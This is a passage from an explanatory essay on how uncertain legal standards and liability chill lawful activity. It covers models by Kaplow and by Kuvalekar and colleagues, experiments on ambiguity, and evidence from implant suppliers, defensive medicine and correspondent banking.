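| $400 | 80 | 4.0 | 90 | 2.3 |
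| $1,000 | 50 | 2.5 | 75 | 1.9 |
| $1,600 | 20 | 1.0 | 60 | 1.5 |
| $2,000 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1.3 |

Stronger proof reduces the number of innocent people sanctioned at the two lower sanctions, as most people would expect, but increases it at the two higher ones. For small changes, Kaplow's general condition for an increase is that b_B × f_B(b_B) is greater than 1 − F_B(b_B). In this example, the condition holds whenever the expected sanction on a benign act is above $50.

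The bottom row also shows why the number of wrongful punishments is a poor measure of how well a system treats innocent people. Before the change, the court punished no innocent people because nobody dared to act. *Burden of Proof* gives a similar example. Police hand out parking tickets at random, and a court upholds half of them by tossing a coin. Paying the meter makes no difference, so nobody pays, and everyone the court punishes is therefore guilty.

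A stricter standard of proof can also hurt innocent people by weakening deterrence. Kaplow distinguishes monitoring, in which officials watch for suspicious acts, from investigation, which starts only after someone has done visible harm. A murder investigation may lead to the wrong person, so if a stricter standard leads to more murders, there will be more investigations and more chances to accuse an innocent person. When enforcement relies on investigation, deterring harmful acts also reduces the fear of mistaken punishment. An enforcer that has to act before a catastrophe cannot wait for visible harm, so it would depend mainly on monitoring and inspection.

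Some chilling can be worthwhile because inspection costs money. If a dangerous activity needs an inspection every time, and the inspection costs more than the activity is worth, society is better off without the activity, even when the operator would have been safe. *Burden of Proof* notes that inspection fees already discourage dangerous activities that are too small to cover them.

### Heavy penalties with strict proof

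A heavier sanction alone increases chilling, but Kaplow finds that a heavier sanction combined with stricter proof can reduce it. Suppose the court in the example doubles the sanction to $800 and demands enough extra evidence to halve p_H, from 40% to 20%. The expected sanction on a harmful act is still $80, so deterrence is the same. But the false-positive probability falls by more than half, because the court drops its weakest cases, which include the highest proportion of innocent people. If it falls from 10% to 2.5%, the expected sanction on a benign act falls from $20 to $10, and half of the people who had given up their benign acts now go ahead with them.

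This argument holds when monitoring costs the same however many people act and when sanctions cost society nothing, as with a fine that only transfers money. It can fail when each extra act requires another audit, when the sanction is prison, or when enforcement starts with an investigation. It also assumes that people are risk-neutral, which is doubtful for a researcher whom the larger fine would ruin.

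### When better evidence makes people more afraid

Another way to help innocent people is to improve the evidence. In Kaplow's model, a more accurate court can punish more of the guilty and fewer of the innocent at the same time. If the false-positive probability falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and nothing else changes, ten more people in every hundred go ahead with benign acts at the $400 sanction, for an average gain of $15 each. Society should pay no more for the improvement than this gain plus the value of any extra deterrence.

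The people in that model know whether their acts are harmful, but a doctor choosing an operation has to guess whether it will do harm, and can prove only part of what the guess is based on. Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider (2022) show in *The Wrong Kind of Information* that better evidence can leave society worse off under these conditions.

Their model has three players. An agent chooses between a risky project and a safe alternative. A court may punish the agent if the project fails. A designer, in effect the legislature, sets the maximum punishment in advance. In one of their examples, a doctor is deciding whether to deliver a baby by caesarean section. Some doctors want only what is best for the patient, while others are biased towards the operation, which pays more and can be scheduled.

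The doctor receives two signals about whether the operation will succeed. One is verifiable, meaning a court can look at it later, such as an examination showing the baby's position. The other is unverifiable, such as a judgement based on experience. Each signal is either good or bad and is right more often than not. Given the true outcome, the signals are independent of each other. The main version of the model covers cases where the operation is worth doing if at least one signal is good.

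A well-meaning doctor, like society, gains 1 from a success and loses 1 from a failure. A biased doctor gains 1 from operating, whatever the outcome. The court wants to punish biased doctors and spare well-meaning ones, but it can punish only after a failure. It sees the examination result but not the doctor's private judgement. In the model, well-meaning doctors are common enough that the court would not convict without some further sign of bias.

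If the examination favoured the operation, both kinds of doctor operate. The court then can't infer anything about the doctor's motives from a failure, so it doesn't punish. The difficult case is an unfavourable examination, when society wants the doctor to operate only if experience favours it.

Let q be the chance of success when the examination is bad but the doctor's own judgement is good. A well-meaning doctor who expects a punishment F after a failure operates only if q − (1 − q)(1 + F) is positive. The heaviest punishment this doctor will risk is therefore

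F_u = (2q − 1)/(1 − q)

Let r be the chance of success when both signals are bad. A biased doctor operates if 1 − (1 − r)F is positive, so the lightest punishment that stops this doctor is

F_b = 1/(1 − r)

Let F_b be the smallest punishment that discourages the biased doctor, and F_u the smallest that frightens the well-meaning one. If F_b is below F_u, a punishment between the two can discourage only the biased doctor. If F_b is above F_u, any punishment large enough to stop the biased doctor also makes the well-meaning one ignore experience, so the designer must either accept that or let every doctor operate without fear of punishment.

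The table works out the two punishments when 9 in 13 operations would succeed, a figure that Kuvalekar and colleagues use in their graphs.

| Accuracy of the examination | Accuracy of the doctor's judgement | Lightest punishment that stops a biased doctor | Heaviest punishment a well-meaning doctor will risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 1.32 | 1.89 |
| 75% | 75% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 75% | 1.19 | 0.69 |
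| 80% | 80% | 1.14 | 1.25 |

As the examination improves from 70% to 80% accuracy, a bad result becomes a stronger sign that the operation will fail, so both doctors see a greater risk of punishment. The well-meaning doctor's willingness to operate falls faster because this doctor also cares about the failure itself. With an 80% accurate examination, an operation that the doctor's experience favours still has a 63% chance of success after a bad result and is worth doing. But a well-meaning doctor will refuse to do it if the punishment is heavy enough to stop a biased one.

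When 55% of doctors are well-meaning, society's average payoff drops from about 0.51 to 0.47 as the accuracy of the examination passes 75%. By 80% accuracy the payoff returns to about 0.51, because the better examination catches more bad operations and the doctor's judgement has less to add. The danger is in a middle range, where the evidence is good enough to make a doctor look guilty but can't yet replace the doctor's judgement. With nearly perfect verifiable evidence, punishing every failure heavily would work well.

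Better private judgement has the opposite effect. In the last row of the table, the doctor's accuracy rises to 80%. The well-meaning doctor becomes more confident when experience favours operating, and the biased doctor who sees two bad signals has more reason to expect failure and punishment. A punishment between 1.14 and 1.25 again separates the two doctors. Kuvalekar and colleagues prove that in their main model, better unverifiable information never reduces society's payoff.

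That result depends on what the court is trying to find out. In the main model, it asks whether the doctor's motives were bad. If it asks instead whether the doctor's information was bad, better private judgement can reduce welfare unless well-meaning doctors are common enough. Better verifiable evidence can do harm in either case.

In this model, the court could not solve the problem by punishing doctors who are too cautious. A biased doctor is always at least as willing to operate as a well-meaning one, so deciding not to operate makes a doctor look better motivated. A court that wants to punish only bad motives would therefore never punish a doctor for not operating.

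A limit on punishment helps more. Kuvalekar and colleagues consider an enforcer that can choose any punishment after a failure. When F_b is above F_u, nobody facing such an enforcer acts against unfavourable verifiable evidence, and society loses the option of leaving everyone unpunished when that would be better. The loss comes from the lack of a binding limit set in advance. An enforcer with overwhelming power would have to accept such a limit from someone else or impose it on itself.

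The model also applies to other people who must defend a decision using only part of the information they had when they made it. Kuvalekar and colleagues mention an official who approves a project that might be overpriced, a president who relies on secret intelligence, and a chief executive who buys another company. In each case, a well-meaning person can avoid blame by following the report that outsiders will later read.

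### A buffer around free speech

If courts cannot avoid mistakes, legal rules can shift more of them onto conduct that matters less. In the railway example, announcing a more permissive standard brought the railway back to the best level of risk. US free-speech law uses a similar remedy in defamation cases. A public official who sues over a false statement must prove that the publisher knew it was false or acted with reckless disregard for the truth. A newspaper that was merely careless is therefore not liable, even though its false story did not itself deserve protection.

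Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, gave a general justification for this practice. Courts make mistakes, and a publisher with a true story can't be sure of proving it. If wrongly punishing valuable speech is worse than wrongly excusing harmful speech, the law should protect some speech it could otherwise punish. With this buffer, people who stay clear of the legal line can still say everything worth saying.

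Kaplow's equation describes the same tradeoff. The buffer gives up some deterrence of false statements to keep more true ones. The case for the buffer is stronger when a true statement benefits people other than the speaker. Suppose a newspaper expects to earn $10 from a story that is worth $1,000 to its readers. It will drop the story if the expected sanction exceeds $10, and society will lose far more than the newspaper does. Kaplow leaves these benefits out of his basic model but notes that they would be easy to add.

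Leslie Kendrick, another legal scholar, objected in 2013 that defenders of these rules assume the size of the chilling effect without showing it. Kendrick accepts that the effect may be real, but the argument for a buffer does not establish how wide the buffer should be. Publishers could be liable for carelessness, for recklessness, or only for deliberate lies, and each standard would silence a different number of true stories and allow a different number of false ones. Kendrick argues that existing studies do not support the particular requirements courts have chosen, and that fear of chilling probably cannot by itself justify one requirement over another.

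In later work Kendrick argued that a speaker's state of mind matters to free speech for reasons unrelated to chilling. Alexander (2016), in *Free Speech and Speaker's Intent*, disagrees, arguing that whether a speaker knew the words would cause harm should affect their protection only so far as punishing that speaker would chill other people's speech. If Alexander is right, the case for these rules depends entirely on the amount of chilling, which Kendrick says nobody has measured. The US Supreme Court has never said how much chilling is enough to make a law unconstitutional.

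Kendrick's objection also applies to Kaplow's equation. To use the equation, a court would need to know how many people are close to abandoning a benign act and how much those acts are worth. Court records cannot provide this information, because people who abandon an act never appear in them. *Burden of Proof* concedes that the information is hard to obtain, but argues that this justifies an easier rule only if that rule is a reasonable substitute.

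## Do people respond to unclear law as the models predict?

Laboratory researchers can observe the people who do not appear in court records. They can set the best level of an activity, make the legal limit uncertain by a known amount and see who holds back.

Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, ran the experiment that comes closest to Calfee and Craswell's model. Participants chose how far to take an activity under a legal threshold that varied by an amount the researchers controlled. When the threshold varied a little, participants chose less than the efficient level. As it varied more, they chose higher levels and eventually exceeded the efficient one, much as the railway did in the model. They also complied with the standard less often.

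The participants departed from the theory in two ways. Even the smallest variability made individual choices erratic, so people did not settle on a common safety margin as the model's identical railways would. They also overcomplied only when variability was low. This suggests that overcompliance occurs over a narrower range of variability than Schwartz expected, although nobody knows where a real statute would fall on the experiment's scale.

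### How dislike of risk changes the margin

The railway in the basic model is risk-neutral. A risk-averse railway would pay something extra to avoid the chance of a large loss.

Calfee and Craswell add this preference to the full damage rule in an appendix. Suppose we measure how bad a loss is for the railway on a scale where losing nothing counts as zero and paying the full L(x∗) counts as L(x∗). Each further dollar hurts a risk-averse railway more than the one before, so by the time it is paying L(x∗), one more dollar counts as more than a dollar. Call this weight u. At the best level, one more unit of fire risk changes the railway's expected payoff by

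[1 − u × F(x∗)]L′(x∗) − f(x∗)L(x∗)

If u is 1, this is the risk-neutral formula. As u rises, the escape term shrinks and the jump term stays the same, so the railway becomes more cautious. In the railway example with w = 4, the escape term was 2.5 and the jump term about 1.56, so the railway took too much risk. If u is 1.5 and the best level is still 5, the escape term falls to 1.25, below the jump term, and the railway gains by cutting its risk below 5. Moderate risk aversion can therefore turn undercompliance into overcompliance.

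It makes no difference to a railway that already stays where no court could hold it liable, as under a very large fixed penalty.

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown odds. Given one urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls and another with 100 red and blue balls in an unknown mixture, many people would rather bet on the first, whichever colour they need to draw. A firm whose lawyers put its chance of liability somewhere between 10% and 50% may plan as if the figure were 45%, and so stay further from the legal limit than a firm that plans on the midpoint, 30%. But ambiguity aversion gives the firm a reason to move further from the limit only if the odds of liability are lower or clearer there.

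### Uncertain fines and uncertain detection

Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004), in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, tested both kinds of aversion on 44 undergraduates at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In each of 27 rounds, a participant could keep 40 shekels (about $8) or take 30 more and risk being caught and fined. At the end, the researchers picked two rounds at random and paid participants what they had earned in them.

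The gamble was always favourable, so a risk-neutral participant would have taken the extra money every time. In some rounds, for example, there was a 10% chance of a 60-shekel fine, an average loss of 6 shekels against a gain of 30. The researchers then made the fine, the chance of detection or both uncertain without changing the averages. In this example, the fine might be either 50 or 70 shekels, and the chance of detection either 5% or 15%. Sometimes participants knew that the two possibilities were equally likely, and sometimes they did not know the odds. The table shows how often they took the money.

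| Chance of detection | Fine known | Two possible fines, equally likely | Two possible fines, odds unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 57% | 40% | 37% |
| Two possible chances, equally likely | 45% | 33% | 29% |
| Two possible chances, odds unknown | 39% | 33% | 23% |

Most of the drop came from replacing a known figure with two possible ones. Hiding the odds as well had a smaller and only marginally significant effect, so the experiment is weaker evidence for ambiguity aversion than for a general dislike of uncertainty.

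Ordinary risk aversion can explain why people avoided variable fines, but not why they avoided variable detection. If the chance of detection is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the overall chance of being caught is 10%. Someone who calculated correctly would treat this the same as a fixed 10% chance, as the risk-neutral firm does in Baker and Raskolnikov's model, but the students took the money less often when the chance varied.

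They might have behaved differently if every option had meant losing money. Earlier research found that people facing only losses tend to gamble, for example by choosing a 25% chance of losing $20 over a certain loss of $5. Baker and colleagues describe tax experiments in which people who owed tax were more likely to claim a doubtful deduction than people who were due a refund. So a company that sees compliance as a certain loss might gamble when fines are uncertain, while one considering a new venture holds back.

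Experienced drivers also disliked uncertain detection, but not always. Barnum and Nagin (2021), in *Ambiguity and legal compliance*, showed 1,147 of them videos of a car speeding on an interstate highway. The drivers generally chose to speed less when the chance of being caught was more ambiguous. Ambiguity increased deterrence when that chance was low but reduced deterrence when the chance was high, perhaps because doubt about a near-certain penalty mostly gives people hope of escaping it. An enforcer that catches almost everyone would then gain no extra deterrence from keeping its methods secret.

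*Ambiguity and enforcement* similarly concludes that police who want to reduce crime should hide their patrol plans from criminals who dislike uncertainty and reveal them to criminals who like it.

### Does ignorance of the line make people careful?

In all these studies of detection and fines, people knew what was forbidden. Stevenson (2004), in *Toward a New Theory of Notice and Deterrence*, argues that not knowing the law also deters people. Surveys show that most people are ignorant of even important criminal laws where they live, yet deterrence sometimes seems to work. Stevenson's explanation is that people who are unsure of the rules "play it safe" and stay further away from anything that might be a crime.

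Looking up the law may not help people. Stevenson cites a federal prison guard who read New York's firearms statute and concluded, not unreasonably, that its exemption for "peace officers" applied to federal guards. The court disagreed, and the guard's mistake was no defence.

Stevenson considers overdeterrence a small danger in criminal law because most crimes are not close to any socially valuable activity. Society loses little if people avoid anything resembling robbery. This reasoning doesn't apply to Felten's research on copy protection, or to other useful work that closely resembles a crime. The view that people play it safe when the law is unclear rests on economists' general findings about uncertainty, which mostly concern unknown odds rather than unclear rules.

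In *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, Feldman and Teichman (2009) gave several hundred students in Israel and the United States different versions of one hypothetical scenario. The expected sanction was always the same, but the uncertainty came from imprecise law in some versions and from imperfect enforcement of a clear law in others. Students were less willing to comply when the law was imprecise.

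This is a problem for any model that multiplies the probabilities together, since in such a model a 50% chance that an act is illegal should deter as much as a 50% chance of being caught for an act that is certainly illegal. Vague law could still cause chilling. The study compared vague law with an imperfectly enforced clear law, not with the best level of conduct, so the students who faced a vague law may still have been more careful than society would want.

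### Unclear rules as an excuse

People might comply less with a vague law partly because they can tell themselves they are not really breaking it. Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, studied this with a computer task. Each of 1,620 American online workers had to move a circle past a traffic light to a finish line. They started with £1 and lost 5 pence every second until they finished. The stated rule was to wait for green, but there was no punishment for breaking it.

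When the light went straight from red to green after 12 seconds, 58% waited. In another version, the light turned yellow after 9 seconds and green after 12, an order unfamiliar to American drivers, and only 39% waited for green. The share who moved on red did not change, so the whole difference came from people who moved on yellow, which saved them at most 15 pence.

Seeing another participant break the rule had a similar effect. When people saw someone move after 9 seconds, while the light was still red, 39% waited. Adding the yellow light did not reduce compliance further, which suggests that one excuse was enough for many people. Seeing someone obey the rule raised compliance only slightly, to 64%. In a follow-up study with 1,606 people, Molleman and colleagues found that the yellow light also reduced disapproval of those who moved early.

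The rule was clear, since yellow is not green, but the yellow light gave people an excuse to break it. There was no punishment, so nobody had a reason to be cautious. The experiment therefore shows what people do when they have an excuse and, unlike a firm that could lose its licence, nothing to fear.

People do not always look for excuses, even when they could profit from them. *Norms as obligations* (Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill, 2025) used a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another. According to UniDistance Suisse's project summary, *Normen als Verpflichtungen*, participants searched less for information that would justify a selfish choice when a legal norm applied. Compliance was high whether the norm called for generosity or selfishness. The researchers take this as evidence that people treat law as an obligation and not just as another cost.

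Leibovitch and Teichman (2025), in *Normative Ambiguity, Social Norms, and the Expressive Power of Law*, found that law influenced perceived norms most in morally ambiguous situations. The influence weakened when people learned more morally relevant facts. A vague law in a new field may therefore give people little guidance when they would have been most willing to follow it.

Some people fall short of a general standard simply because they don't know what it requires. In *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance* (2018), participants editing a text did better with specific instructions than with a vague standard. Those given the standard needed more guidance, which is a separate problem from fearing punishment or using vagueness as an excuse.

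### What decides between caution and excuse

Fear of punishment leads people to give up an act only if doing so lowers their risk of being punished. In Kaplow's model, a person who gives up a benign act avoids all risk of being sanctioned by mistake. Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, designed a game in which innocent people could not avoid that risk.

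One participant in each pair could take money meant for charity. If that participant left it alone, the money might still disappear by chance. The other participant, acting as a judge, saw only whether the money was gone and then decided whether to impose a fine. Suppose 40 out of 100 participants take the money, and the money disappears by chance for half of the other 60. Judges then see 70 cases of missing money, and 30 of them involve an innocent person.

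Adding this uncertainty made people more likely to take the money. Someone who may be fined anyway has less to gain from honesty. Feess and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Rizzolli and Stanca, in which punishing the innocent weakened deterrence more than letting the guilty go free.

The judges reacted to uncertainty too. When they could not be sure who was guilty, they punished less often if the fine was higher, which reduced the deterrent effect of raising it. When guilt was certain, a higher fine did not significantly change how often they punished. In a related game, Baumann and Friehe (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, found that potential violators responded strongly to the expected probability of punishment but not to the size of the sanction. Both results complicate the theory's advice about penalties, because a heavier penalty may deter people less than the formula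 predicts and may make judges more reluctant to impose it.

The experiments suggest that unclear law makes people cautious when they expect a serious penalty and can avoid it by holding back. Felten's team was in that position, because withdrawing the paper removed the immediate threat of a lawsuit. People are more likely to use unclear law as an excuse when the penalty is small or absent, a permissive reading is profitable, and others would forgive them for acting on it. The degree of vagueness also matters, because Hoeppner and Lyhs found that caution gave way to undercompliance as their standard became more variable. The overall pattern is an inference from separate studies, which differ in too many ways to show how much each condition contributes.

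### From students to governments and firms

The direction of these effects probably carries over to large organisations better than the magnitude does. The Jerusalem students could gain about $6 by breaking the rule, and the online workers could save only pennies. Baker and colleagues warn that people's attitudes to small and large risks differ. Students who turn down a favourable gamble over a few dollars are not protecting themselves from ruin, so we can infer little from their caution about how much a firm would pay to avoid closure. A large company facing a routine fine is likely to be closer to risk-neutral than the students were, but it may be far more cautious if the penalty would put it out of business.

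People who decide for an organisation may have reason to be more cautious than the organisation itself. An official or manager may lose a job over a violation that the government or company would easily survive, and may gain little personally from the project. The experiments do not capture this because participants decided for themselves.

Legal staff reduce uncertainty less than one might expect. *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?* models lawyers and judges who both make random errors when working out what the law requires. The model predicts that lawyers will often give very different odds for the same case, and that each lawyer's estimate will depend heavily on how that lawyer would decide it. An experiment with 215 law students and four cases largely supported these predictions. Practising lawyers know more than students, but when a rule is new, they too have no earlier decisions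 to help them estimate how a court will read it.

A firm that consults one lawyer may therefore keep a wide margin while its competitor, with a different lawyer, keeps almost none. A firm that consults several lawyers can choose the answer it prefers. Having followed that advice would be a better excuse than a yellow light, because the firm could show the advice to a court.

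## What have firms and professionals given up under uncertain liability?

Experimenters cannot threaten participants with bankruptcy or prison, so evidence about higher stakes has to come from real lawsuits and changes in the law. These rarely vary only one thing at a time. Vague rules often carry heavy penalties, and people who retreat from them may give up harmful conduct as well as lawful conduct.

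### A supplier with five cents at stake

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading US maker of jaw joint implants. Surgeons liked the product at first, but later found that it broke into fragments and that patients were losing bone. Facing many lawsuits, Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied a polymer for the implants. According to Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, each implant held about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from them in total. It faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but defending itself took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

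DuPont stopped selling materials for all permanent implants, though it kept supplying makers of other medical devices. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced similar litigation over silicone breast implants, left the permanent implant market in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared product liability suits. Heart valves and pacemakers needed the same kinds of material, so companies that had nothing to do with jaw implants lost their suppliers too.

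Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawal with a model of a supplier that sells to a small, risky market and a large, safe one. For illustration, suppose 100 implant makers would each buy one unit of polymer, the most they would pay is spread evenly from $0 to $100, and the polymer costs almost nothing to make. The supplier's profit is highest at a price of $50, when half of the implant makers buy and it earns $2,500. If each sale also brings an expected legal cost of $40, the best price rises to $70, only 30 implant makers buy, and profit falls to $900. Once the legal cost reaches $100, no price that anyone would pay can cover it, and the supplier stops selling to implant makers.

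Now suppose that the supplier's other markets are 99 times as large as the implant market and earn it $247,500. Leaving the implant market costs it 1% of its original profit, so it has almost as much reason as before to develop new polymers. The implant makers cannot work without the material, so they lose all their profit.

The supplier weighs the legal cost against its own earnings from the sale, which may be a tiny fraction of what the implant is worth to a patient. A newspaper makes the same calculation when it drops a valuable story that would earn it only $10. The implant makers could have promised to pay the supplier's legal costs, and many of the suppliers that stayed demanded such promises along with proof of insurance. But a small firm's promise is worth little if the firm goes bankrupt, as Vitek did. Negotiating separate contracts with many small buyers probably also cost a lot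 compared with the profit on the sales. DuPont's wealth may have increased its risk of being sued, because people with a weak case gain most by suing someone who can pay a large award.

### The implants that nobody invented

Galasso and Luo compared US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the product failures themselves could have discouraged inventors. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990. After that, implant patenting was 36% lower than if it had kept pace with other devices, and the gap widened as more suppliers withdrew. Applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new high-risk implants also fell. Patenting of the polymers did not fall, even at DuPont.

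Galasso and Luo conclude that the suppliers' withdrawal was an important cause of the decline in implant patenting, though not necessarily the only one. Two medical scandals could also have put patients off implants in general, or made implant makers afraid of being sued themselves. But in hospital data on 32 procedures, Galasso and Luo found no significant drop in those that used implants. Implant patenting by US firms also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which faced the same American patients and liability laws but could more easily buy polymers abroad.

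The loss to society is harder to measure. Galasso and Luo put the value of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they call the figure illustrative, and it does not fully account for injuries the devices might have caused. The number of patents fell among the most heavily cited as well as the least cited, so the loss probably included some good ideas.

Unclear law was only part of the problem, because the lawsuits themselves hurt suppliers. Courts already had doctrines that protected suppliers whose materials were not defective in themselves, and those who sued DuPont never won at trial. The model combines expected damages, legal fees, lost time and dislike of uncertainty into a single figure for legal cost, and the patent data are not enough to separate them.

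The remedy suggests that the cost of defending a case had deterred suppliers. In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which lets a supplier that had no part in designing or making an implant ask a court to dismiss it from the case early. Suppliers invoked the Act five times over the next 18 years and succeeded each time. Courts already gave similar protection, so the Act's main effect was probably to make that protection cheaper to use. Implant patenting recovered within four or five years, although implant makers had also been looking for new materials and offering suppliers stronger guarantees. Patenting did not then rise above its old level, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than postponed.

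### What happens when the maker is sued

DuPont could leave the implant market because implants hardly mattered to its business. A company that mainly makes medical devices has more to lose by leaving, and it can also make its products safer. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020, a period when plaintiffs filed more than 215,000 cases against 16 of them.

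Litigation was active for about seven years on average. During that time, the defendants were about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new product in the affected category. Competitors in the same category also cut back, by about half as much. But the defendants did not introduce fewer products in other categories, and their patenting did not slow.

Firms were again introducing new products at their earlier rate around the second year after a case ended, however long the case had lasted. They therefore seem to have been waiting for the litigation to finish, and they had two reasons to wait. A plaintiff might use a redesigned product as evidence that the original was defective, and nobody yet knew what level of safety the courts and the FDA would expect. Only the second reason comes from an unclear standard, and the study cannot show how much of the delay was due to it.

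Some of the delay may have been worthwhile. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with devices introduced during and after litigation, and firms applied for more safety-related patents while they were being sued. Galasso and Luo did not know how often doctors used each device, so they could not calculate the risk to a patient.

The main doubt about the 40% figure is whether the lawsuits caused the decline, since bad publicity could lead to both lawsuits and fewer new products. When Galasso and Luo controlled for trends within each firm's narrowest technology areas, the estimate fell by half and was only weakly significant. They then looked for cases where something unrelated to product development had changed the number of lawsuits. From 1999 to 2019, an FDA programme kept 5.8 million reports of device problems out of public view. Only the public reports made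 lawsuits more likely, presumably because plaintiffs' lawyers search the public database for cases. A 2008 Supreme Court decision also shielded devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review from many state-law claims. Estimates based on these two changes also showed a decline, and it was larger than the original figure.

Galasso and Luo conclude that product liability in the United States does not generally chill innovation substantially. Two earlier studies, one of them their own, found that firms facing greater expected liability did more research or patenting. But their 45 firms were all industry leaders, so the study can't show whether small companies stayed out of the market. The conclusion also applies to companies sued over their own products. The implant episode was much more damaging because the liability fell on a supplier with little to gain and no control over the finished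 product. Galasso and Luo think the same could happen in artificial intelligence and robotics, where many innovators are start-ups that depend on large suppliers.

### Doctors who could not be sued

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they choose a treatment partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. They may order tests that the patient doesn't need, which is overcompliance, or turn away risky patients whom they could lawfully treat, which is a chilling effect.

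KevinMD's *Over 90 percent of physicians admit to practicing defensive medicine* (2005) quotes a survey of 824 physicians, 93% of whom reported practicing defensive medicine. In the same survey, 42% said they had restricted their work in the previous three years, for example by giving up procedures prone to complications. According to *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005), a press release from the survey's funder, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the doctors worked in six high-risk specialties in Pennsylvania, and their defensive practices included avoiding patients with complex problems.

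Such answers show that the fear is common, but they are a poor guide to its cost, because doctors have to judge their own motives and many would like malpractice law to change. *Physicians attribute higher costs to defensive medicine*, in Medical Economics, reports a Gallup survey of 462 physicians, who attributed 26% of all US health spending to defensive medicine but thought the cost was lower in their own practices.

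Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, avoided this problem by studying patients who could not sue. During the study period, active-duty members of the US armed forces could not sue for malpractice if they were treated at a military facility. Family members treated there could sue, as could anyone treated at a civilian hospital.

The study compared active-duty patients treated on base, where they could not sue, with those treated off base, where they could. Because base and civilian hospitals might differ in other ways, Frakes and Gruber adjusted for the gap between them among patients who could sue in either place. They also studied the closure of some base hospitals, which moved active-duty patients to off-base care. By either method, immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by about 5%. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary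 of the research, reports that diagnostic testing was 22% lower for patients who could not sue. Death and readmission rates did not suggest that these patients received worse care, although the evidence was not conclusive.

The strongest objection is that military medicine is unusual. More of its doctors are salaried, whereas doctors paid per test have a reason besides liability to order one. Active-duty patients are also healthier than most. Frakes and Gruber describe the evidence as suggestive.

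Other methods give both larger and smaller figures. *Malpractice Claim Fears and the Costs of Treating Medicare Patients* linked a survey of doctors' fears to the bills of their elderly patients and attributed 8% to 20% of costs to defensive medicine. The 20% figure assumes a scenario in which doctors have no fear of claims. This is close to the situation on military bases, where Frakes and Gruber found a much smaller effect. The different patients may explain part of the gap, but anxious doctors may also order more tests regardless of the law. A review article, also called *Defensive Medicine*, reports that most estimates of the total are below 3% of US health spending. It puts purely defensive care at 2.9% of inpatient costs and partly defensive care at another 10.1%, so the estimate depends heavily on how one counts care given for mixed motives.

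The same review describes a study in which doctors with expensive hospital patients had a 0.3% chance of a claim each year, compared with 1.5% for doctors whose patients cost about half as much. If the extra spending caused the difference, doctors, like Calfee and Craswell's railway, have an incentive to take more precaution because it lowers their chance of liability.

In childbirth the effect goes the other way. Frakes and Gruber (2020), in *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, found that doctors who could not be sued performed more caesarean sections, with no measurable harm to patients. MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?* gives the increase as about 4%. Doctors can be blamed for operations that go wrong, so fear of a lawsuit can lead them to treat less, as in Kuvalekar and colleagues' model of the same decision. Frakes and Gruber's study doesn't show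 whether the operations prevented by fear of liability were useful or unnecessary.

None of these studies isolates the effect of vagueness. Immunity removes the doubt about what "reasonable care" means, but it also removes the damages, the legal fees and the stress of being sued. Doctors would still take some extra precautions under a clear rule with heavy penalties, and some of those precautions would be worth taking.

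### Banks that cut off whole countries

Banks pass on fear of liability much as polymer suppliers did. A small bank in Bosnia, for example, usually has no account with an American importer's bank, so it relies on a correspondent bank, a large international bank that holds its deposits and handles its payments abroad. The correspondent earns fees for this but may face prosecution if a criminal or a sanctioned country is behind one of the payments.

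In June 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas received an $8.9 billion fine for violating US sanctions against Sudan, Cuba and Iran. The largest earlier fine of this kind was $1.9 billion, and BNP Paribas had set aside only $1.1 billion for legal costs. Correspondent banks were already reducing their foreign relationships, and the fine sped up their withdrawal.

In *Broken Relationships*, Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023) studied what happened to exporters when local banks lost correspondent banks in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey between 2011 and 2020. They asked local banks which correspondents they had lost, mapped the banks' branches, and compared exporters near branches of banks that had lost correspondents with similar exporters elsewhere. Firms near those branches became less likely to export, and those that continued exported less. Higher sales at home made up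 for only part of the loss, so total revenue fell and firms eventually laid off workers. In a newer version of *Broken Relationships*, Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues add that small and medium-sized firms had especially large declines and that some firms closed.

Exports in the affected and unaffected areas had followed similar trends before the correspondent banks withdrew, and the withdrawals were unrelated to a range of local conditions. This suggests that the banks weren't simply leaving places where business was already getting worse. Trade data from 17 countries in the region, though less precise, also showed slower growth in exports and imports where more correspondents had left.

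The exporters lost lawful trade without being accused of anything. Borchert and colleagues did not measure how much crime the banks' withdrawal prevented, though they say that high fines appear to have stopped banks from violating sanctions since the BNP Paribas case. Some payments moved to other banks. In *How the withdrawal of global correspondent banks hurts Emerging Europe* (2021), Borchert, de Haas and colleagues report that the 93 local banks surveyed had partly replaced their lost correspondents with Russian and Austrian ones. If suspicious payments took the same route, the withdrawal prevented less crime than the number of closed accounts suggests.

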